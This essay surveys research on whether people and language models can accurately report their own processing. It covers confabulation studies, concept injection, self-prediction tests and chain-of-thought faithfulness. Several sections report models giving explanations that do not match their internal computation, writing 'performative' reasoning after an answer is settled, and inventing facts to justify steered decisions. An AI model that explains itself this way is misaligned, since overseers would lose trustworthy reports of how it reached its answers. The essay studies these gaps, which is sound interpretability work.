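The results contradict the stocking study less directly than they may seem to. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had to compare in a printed table. The researchers shuffled the order of the two homes but never asked people whether the order affected their choice. Someone could know exactly how much they cared about size without knowing that they tended to pick the home on the right.

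### When to trust an explanation

People seem to explain themselves best when the real cause is plausible and they noticed it at the time. The tables of attributes met both conditions. Morris and colleagues also told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and suspect that people would be less accurate about real homes, where nobody lists the attributes for them. Formal training should also help. Nisbett and Wilson found some accuracy in studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who learn explicit rules for weighing evidence, although these professionals may have been reciting the rules.

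People are more likely to confabulate when the real cause is hidden or seems too trivial, and a more plausible one is available. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the order in which they see things, comparisons with what came just before, and things that didn't happen, such as a colleague's failure to smile. In earlier interviews by Michael Storms and Nisbett, people with insomnia blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked smaller causes such as an overheated room. Explanations should be less accurate after a delay, because people forget the real cause and fall back on what usually explains such behaviour.

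A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their explanation is accurate. People who explained choosing a photograph they had not chosen sounded as sure as people who explained their real choice. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate.

An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. When Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he knew exactly how: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That may well have been how he found the answer, but he still couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

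## How accurately can models report their own processing?

Researchers can partly trace how a language model adds 36 and 59, whereas nobody could check how Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintance had remembered his uncle's surname. The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets also examined this sum in a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series.

The model added the numbers by two routes at once. On the approximate route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer and the one the model gave.

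The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This explanation overlaps slightly with the computation they had traced, because both use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no carried 1 in the computation, and the explanation left out the approximate route. They traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method.

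The researchers also confirmed that the last-digit route affects what the model writes. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active when the model works out the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which in effect means adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers think the mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened whatever internal steps led to correct sums, but the model learned to explain addition by imitating people, who usually describe the method they learned at school. This resembles confabulation because the model gave a plausible cause in place of the real one, with no sign of doubt. Someone who knew nothing about the model's activations would probably have given the same explanation.

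The comparison with the split-brain patient is less exact, because the hemisphere that explained the shovel had never received the snow scene, whereas the model could in principle draw on its earlier activations while writing its explanation. A single arithmetic problem also can't show how often models explain themselves wrongly.

### True reports, correct guesses and access

A true report does not prove that a model, or a person, has access to the process it describes. Even if Haiku had carried the 1, its explanation might have been a guess based on how people usually add.

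Lindsey sets three conditions beyond accuracy, two of which concern how a model's internal state influences its report. First, the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Second, the influence must be internal. A model that infers it is obsessed with a topic by rereading its own text does not meet this condition.

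Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in a certain state, not just put that state into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without representing anything about itself. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this condition.

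### Reporting hidden preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the studies of people choosing homes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess from common sense. They invented 100 choosers, each with one type of decision, such as Macbeth buying a flat or Thor buying a refrigerator. The options differed on five attributes, and each chooser gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

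The researchers then *fine-tuned* (further trained) the models on 50 decisions by each chooser. The examples never mentioned the weights. The models learned the preferences well. The weights fitted to their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model.

The researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, in separate conversations that included none of their choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result.

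Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, such as which of two cereals the model predicted Jean Valjean would prefer. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense may have contributed more to accuracy here, since the models' existing preferences about such choices are probably fairly conventional.

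The trained models come close to the 0.80 average in the first study of people choosing homes, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models' figure pools the attributes of all the choosers.

The models' reports were roughly true, and since the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But the models may not have had access to the process of choosing, because training on Macbeth's decisions could also have taught them a fact they could later recall, such as that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that the models introspected. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) leaves the same question open for a method that trains models to describe behaviours they learned in earlier training.

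### Injecting a concept

Researchers can test for access more directly by changing a model's state and checking whether its report changes too. Lindsey did this with concept injection, which he also used in the "bread" experiment. To find the pattern for a word, he recorded the model's activations after "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to one layer while the model answered a question:

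*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the layer's normal activations, *v* is the pattern for the concept and *α* is the strength of the injection.

Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the rule about order, a model that had started writing about bread could have inferred from its own text that there had been an injection.

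At the layer and injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Weak injections often went unreported, while with strong ones the injected concept dominated the reply. In one trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it began to describe its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported the injection.

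Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. He also warns that the experiment can verify only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly. The model may have made up its description of an injected pattern as "overly intense".

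### How a default "no" becomes a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, detect injected patterns. They found *gate* features that push the model towards its default answer that it detects nothing. *Evidence carrier* features in earlier layers respond to injected patterns and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on many of the same gates. The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

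Detecting an injected concept involves more than a single push towards answering "yes". If that were the only effect, injecting the difference between two concepts might trigger a detection, but injecting its exact opposite should not. Both triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts.

Models learn to tell injections from normal processing only after their initial training on text. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo, an open model with released versions from several stages of training. A version trained to imitate good answers still gave many false alarms, but these almost disappeared after *direct preference optimisation*, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. The comparison seems to matter, because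 training on the better answers alone did not work. The improvement did not depend on any particular subject in the training data.

The same later training may also hide part of the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models trained to refuse some requests also learn to deny having internal states. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusals from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. It both detected an injection and named the right concept in only 24.1 per cent of trials, up from 4.6 per cent.

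### Guessing "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) study the gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it. They injected 821 concepts into large Qwen and Llama models. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies at the layer where it detected injections most often, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent at any layer.

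When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. These mistakes looked more like default answers than like the related concepts Qwen should have named if it had some access to the injected content. When Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent.

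The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right ones took between about 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected nearly as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often for most of the later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, then make up the content. A right answer may come from the injection itself, which keeps pushing the model towards the concept as it writes. Lindsey's injections also continued during the reply, so a correct name is weaker evidence of access than the earlier detection.

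Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice a real effect and then invent its cause. Some of the detections are also doubtful. At one layer and injection strength, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to these. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so Lederman and Mahowald don't count results from those layers as evidence of introspection.

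### A "yes" that never reaches the answer

A model can also deny an injection while its activations favour a "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the opening of a conversation with fixed wording. They then removed the injection and asked about it, so any effect had to come through the stored activations.

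At first, an injection barely changed the probability of a "yes", which was 0.2 per cent without one and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document that summarised Lindsey's results and explained how a model could use its earlier states. The probability rose to about 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one.

The researchers also used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations in a middle layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the signal for "yes" emerged around layer 48 of 64, approached 100 per cent between layers 58 and 62, and fell sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, a signal that the final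 answers did not show.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also partly recover which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With the most informative of 24 prompts, this method identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". They accept that an injected pattern can persist in the activations without the model recognising it as injected, so the result is compatible with the guesses of "apple".

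The effect of the added document is harder to interpret. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Some of Qwen's "yes" answers about injections may therefore reflect general uncertainty.

### Detecting an injection or just something odd

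Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. In an added condition, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both done well on a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injection here too. The researchers then gave the models a separate answer option for changes to the text. Llama still performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

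A model could therefore pass the original test by reacting to any irregularity. Even a simple rule of reporting tampering whenever activations became unusually large might do well. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they think models could probably learn to tell the two kinds of interference apart. They couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outside researchers can't alter those models in this way.

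### Comparing a model with an outside observer

A model has *privileged access* if it can use information about itself that an observer can't reliably get from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this access as the main justification for asking models to interpret themselves. The tests for it resemble the studies that paired human choosers with observers.

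*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first from examples of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. It might have worked out what it would answer and then described that answer. An observer couldn't do this, but doing it wouldn't reveal why the model gave that answer.

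Other tests have found no such advantage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), models judged whether sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, with no clear sign that they were reporting their own probabilities. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged the temperature used to generate their own text, which is the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

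Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes probably came from models classifying the input text, which did not require reading their own activations. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues showed that basic classifiers with access only to the input words did as well or better. When they redefined one set of labels so that these no longer matched the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

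Some results are positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations by different models did, even when those models were stronger. Reasoning models may have benefited from seeing their own chains of thought, but explanations by Gemma 3 models, which don't write chains of thought by default, also had this advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise reports privileged access in leading models, using a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer.

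Some of the negative results come from small models, and the studies use such different tasks that they don't directly contradict each other. A model may be able to predict its own answers better than it can report the temperature setting used to sample its words. It could also have an advantage in explaining its behaviour just because it tends to reason about a problem the same way each time.

### Training models to report their own activations

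Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about activations, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. In one task, the researchers replaced some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change, and if so to what. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly in 64.0 per cent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict Qwen's results, did so in 54.1 per cent. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0 per cent.

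The gap was larger when the models had to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect Qwen's answer. Qwen scored 83.4 per cent and Llama 58.1 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for untrained Qwen.

This advantage may have little to do with self-knowledge. In a third task, models described what kinds of text activated particular features in Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did just as well with 77.0, while Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. The scores seem to depend on how closely the explaining model's activations resemble those it has to explain. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a model already works in the right internal format, while a different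 model has to learn to translate.

A model can also learn to give accurate reports without using the activations they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to report simple quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. The reports were very accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running, the reports for late layers were no better than chance at any word except the last. The models had apparently learned to estimate from other clues what the neuron's value would normally be.

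Comparing the two tests separates a correct guess from access:

| Accurate on natural values? | Accurate on replaced values? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model guesses correctly from related information |
| No | Yes | The model detects the interference but can't read the natural value |
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the value it describes |

Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by including replaced values in the training, so that a guess based on the text would often be wrong. The models' reports then matched the replaced values much more closely and became more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text. But the improvement did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training. When the researchers left the model's processing of the text unchanged and used ordinary training to change only how it reported the value, the reports failed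 on replaced values even in early layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that models can't report some of their natural signals unless training also changes the processing that produces them.

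## Does reasoning in words produce the answer or follow it?

People who explain a decision afterwards may have forgotten the real cause or never noticed it. Psychologists can partly avoid this by having people think aloud while solving a problem. But the words might help produce the answer, or they might only accompany a process that would have reached it anyway. The same uncertainty applies to a model's chain of thought, which comes before the answer but may not help produce it.

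### Thinking aloud and giving reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the effect of speaking on thinking depends on what people must put into words. Someone doing mental arithmetic can voice the numbers, which are already in words, while someone picturing a chessboard has to translate the image first. Both report only what they are already thinking about. But if a researcher asks for the reason behind each step, they have to think about something more.

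The theory assumes that short-term memory holds only the few items a person is attending to. People can voice these items without changing the course of their thinking, although putting images into words may slow them down. Explaining their thinking requires information they might not otherwise have considered, so it should change how they think. The theory also implies limits on what thinking aloud can reveal. Someone who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly and has no intermediate step to report. With practice, longer procedures also become automatic, and people can no longer report the steps.

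Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These fragments make sense once the calculation is known. Six times 4 is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times 2 is 12, and adding the 2 makes 14. So 24 × 6 is 144, and 24 × 30 is 720. People who think aloud mostly speak in fragments like these and rarely correct their speech errors, but they do check and correct what they say when they explain their thinking to someone else.

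In an experiment from 1973, 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as 20 who worked silently, but took around 50 per cent longer. In a 1960s study by Gagné and Smith, however, having to state a reason for each move helped people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move a stack of discs from one peg to another. They needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. A follow-up study found a similar benefit when people gave their reasons silently, so looking for reasons probably helped more than saying them aloud.

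*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same tasks silently. Thinking aloud had an effect of *r* = −0.03 on performance, which is indistinguishable from zero, but describing or explaining thoughts improved performance. All the methods tended to slow people down.

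There is some direct evidence that people thought in the same way whether or not they spoke, which equal scores alone don't prove. In one comparison, seven people who thought aloud while looking for proofs in logic explored much the same routes as 64 who worked silently. However, an average effect close to zero doesn't rule out exceptions, and some later studies found that talking made people worse at recognising faces and solving puzzles that require a sudden insight.

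For people, then, words that help produce an answer can be a less accurate record of how they ordinarily think. Thinking aloud can record ordinary thinking well because it changes so little. People do better when they give reasons, but those reasons no longer show how they would have solved the problem without giving them.

Like giving reasons, writing a chain of thought often improves performance. But a model's later passes can also use whatever it has written, so the text may serve the purpose that short-term memory serves for a person. We have to test whether it does in each case.

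### When deliberation does harm

Reasoning can make a model's answer worse, which is one sign that it affects the answer. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, selected six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. Leading models of the time also did much worse on three of these tasks when they used a chain of thought.

In the largest drop, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. The two models' training also differed, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole gap. On the other three tasks, chains of thought sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. So if reasoning makes people worse at a task, that is a useful warning that it may do the same to a model, but not a reliable prediction.

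*BrainBench* (2026) found similarly mixed results for common-sense questions. Longer reasoning helped with questions about what someone meant in a social situation, where a model could reconsider an overly literal first reading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models failed more often on questions about what other people believe or want when their reasoning was longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so the extra text was probably part of the cause, though models may also write more when a question is hard. The models often started from one of the answer options and looked for a way to justify it. They did better when they had to work out an answer before comparing it with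 the options.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Researchers can test more directly whether the reasoning affects the answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. The best-known early tests are in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a large Anthropic chat model that predated the first reasoning models. The chat model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

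In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the other three probably made no difference. Results varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time for algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time for three sets of school science questions.

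The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning, and in one example this changed its answer. In the problem, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model continued from there and got 6 per cent. This wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

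Two further tests checked whether a chain of thought helps for reasons other than its meaning. In the first, another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against information being encoded in the exact wording. In the second, dots replaced all the reasoning, which gave the model extra computation but no useful text. Its accuracy was no better than with no reasoning at all, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of a chain of thought.

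Reasoning can affect answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent, but cutting it short changed the answers more than on any other set except algebra.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently check how the model reached its answers. Inserting a mistake also tests how a model responds to text it did not write. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models whether statements about historical events contained anachronisms. Each model kept its answer at least 80 per cent of the time when they replaced its reasoning with dots, but every model switched more than half the time when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer.

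The models usually didn't need the reasoning to answer, but they followed it when it was wrong. Changing an answer by inserting a mistake therefore shows that the text can affect the answer, but not that the answer normally depends on the model's own text.

### Reading the answer before the text gives it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning as models actually wrote it. They tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains harder science questions that require graduate-level knowledge and often several steps of reasoning.

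At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct, in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point. Simple probes that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that could combine information from many tokens.
- A forced answer came from the same model. The researchers cut off its reasoning and asked it to choose an option immediately.
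- A text reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the question and the reasoning so far. It reported which option the model had settled on, or that the text didn't yet show one.

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the text reader matched them only later. The forced answers show that the model could already use the information about the answer in its activations, which the probe alone would not show.

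Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose:

gap = | rate of gain for the probe − rate of gain for the text reader |

They smoothed the curves, calculated the rates over each twentieth of the reasoning, and averaged the differences. The following table uses invented numbers and treats each rise as a straight line. A gain of 0.10 means accuracy rose by 10 percentage points from start to end.

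| Invented example | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of the text reader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 85% to 95% (gain 0.10) | 45% to 95% (gain 0.50) | 0.40 |
| Hard questions | 40% to 85% (gain 0.45) | 30% to 75% (gain 0.45) | 0 |

On the invented easy questions, a reader learns a great deal from the reasoning, but it adds little to what the probe could already detect. On the hard ones, the reader and the probe gain at the same rate. But the probe stays 10 points ahead throughout, so a gap of zero between their rates of gain doesn't mean that the text reveals everything the activations do.

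Measured with the probe, the gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. Forced answers gave similar gaps of 0.505 and 0.010. For GPT-OSS, the probe gap was 0.435 on the easier questions and still 0.227 on the harder ones, which means much of its reasoning on hard questions lagged behind its activations.

One of the easier questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90 per cent confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence.

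Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*, though the experiment doesn't test whether it is a deliberate show. Developers mainly reward reasoning models for correct answers, which does little to encourage the models to write that they are already confident.

### When a model changes course

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, have made a mistake, or have suddenly noticed something. If they wrote such remarks just as often when they were already sure of the answer, we could learn little from them. Boppana and colleagues checked this in 522 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout.

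These turns occurred in 2.0 per cent of steps in the confident answers and 4.5 per cent in the rest. Outright backtracking was much rarer, at 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. So a change of course is some evidence that the model was uncertain. But the researchers' claim that such turns occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is stronger than these figures support.

It is also unclear whether the written turn comes before or after the internal one. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence in its leading answer, and for turns in the text within ten steps of them. On the easier questions, but not the harder ones, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a jump. In GPT-OSS, the written turns tended to come first. The pattern depended heavily on the jump size and number of steps the researchers chose. A written turn may sometimes follow an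 internal one and sometimes cause it.

### Decisions before the first word

Other researchers have looked for an answer before any reasoning exists and then tried to change it. Cox and colleagues gave their five small models yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport. They recorded the activations just before the reasoning and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

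*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

They then measured how closely the activations for new questions lined up with *w*. The score was the chance that a random "yes" case would line up better than a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Reasoning generally helped most on logic, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent.

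The researchers next added *w* at various strengths while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. This reversed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. When asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw, one model normally answered no. After steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and answered yes. In other cases, the models wrote true facts and then a conclusion that did not follow from them.

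In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to use a software tool. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with scores above 0.90 on the same scale for both models on both sets of tasks. Its accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end.

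At the highest steering strengths, the researchers reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and whether they pushed the model towards or away from using a tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, it explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it noted that the tool didn't match the request, suggested that the user might want to use it anyway, and set the volume to 100. In another case, the researchers steered Qwen away from using a tool to find a hair salon in Pleasanton. It questioned whether it needed the state, wrote almost three times as much as before, and asked the user for more information.

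Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one set of tasks, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen use a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen had invented facts or wishes to support the new decision, and in the other five it had dismissed an obstacle with a weak excuse. Steering away from a tool more often led to long hesitation or wavering. Rationalization was common but not the only response.

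The model's invented reasons resemble the ones people gave for choosing a photograph they had actually rejected. But the model wrote its reasons before it acted, while the people gave theirs after choosing, so the model's reasons may have helped cause its action.

### Is the rest of the reasoning idle?

Researchers may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it, just as someone who knows a friend's tastes may guess what the friend will order before the friend has seen the menu. A probe may detect features of the question that usually lead to a particular answer. Cox and colleagues think that their directions represent general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a specific answer to each question.

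Steering is better evidence, because it shows that these directions can affect the outcome. But both groups kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, and Cox and colleagues continued through the final answer. The model's false written claim that Messi plays basketball may therefore have caused it to answer yes. When a model stated only true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow, the steering must have influenced the answer in some other way. Researchers could separate the two routes by giving the altered reasoning to the same model without steering and checking whether it reaches the same answer.

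Cox and colleagues had much less success with a reasoning model. They could partly predict its answers before it reasoned, but steering seldom changed them. A different method might have worked better. Esakkiraja and colleagues did change the decisions of reasoning models, though on a different kind of task.

Even if a model has a definite answer early on, its later reasoning may check that answer. Someone who is almost sure they turned off the oven may still go back to look. The check usually changes nothing, but it would matter if they were wrong.

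DeepSeek-R1 came close to making such a mistake on a question about Python. The probe first predicted an answer that would have been right for an older version, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe then switched to another answer. A reader who had stopped the model at 90 per cent would have wrongly concluded that the remaining steps were unnecessary.

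Boppana and colleagues measured how much accuracy DeepSeek-R1 would lose if its reasoning were stopped early. On the easier questions, accepting the probe's answer once its confidence reached 95 per cent kept 97 per cent of the model's original accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On the harder questions, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. Most of the later text made no difference to whether the answer was right, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that some of it did.

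Esakkiraja and colleagues likewise found that the decision their probe detected before the model began reasoning matched its final decision more than 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the probe may have been wrong, or the model may have changed its decision while reasoning.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, make the strongest case that much of the later text does little to produce the answer. They tracked the probability that nine open models assigned to the correct answer after each reasoning step on seven sets of questions. They treated a model as committed once this probability passed 30 per cent, and compared that point with where the answer first appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on only 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58 per cent were steps where the text continued but the probability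 barely changed.

A threshold of 30 per cent is a low bar for commitment, since a model split evenly between two answers would pass it. The researchers got similar results with thresholds from 10 to 50 per cent, but those results don't show what would happen with a threshold near 100 per cent.

They also tested whether the steps with no change in probability mattered. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at a no-change step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. The second result is weaker evidence, because a random cut may come before the model has worked out the answer.

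Li and colleagues argue that these results make useful checking less likely. But they selected these steps because the model's probability for the answer had barely changed. A check that found an error would usually have changed that probability, so they would have categorized it differently. If the selected steps were checks, then, most of them found nothing. The results show that these steps were unnecessary in hindsight, but not that a model could have known in advance which ones to skip.

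Cox and colleagues point out that when a model has good reason to be confident in its first answer, it may do better to return to that answer than to follow a mistake in its reasoning. This could explain some of the unacknowledged corrections in which a model writes a wrong number and still answers correctly. But if the first answer was wrong, the same tendency could lead the model to disregard sound reasoning against it.

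### Do hard tasks force the reasoning into the text?

A model can do only so much in one pass, so it should need to write down intermediate results when a problem is long enough. Several of the experiments support this. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied more on their written reasoning for long sums than for short ones. The probe used by Cox and colleagues was weakest on logic, where reasoning helped most. On the harder science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer could be read from its text almost as early as from its activations.

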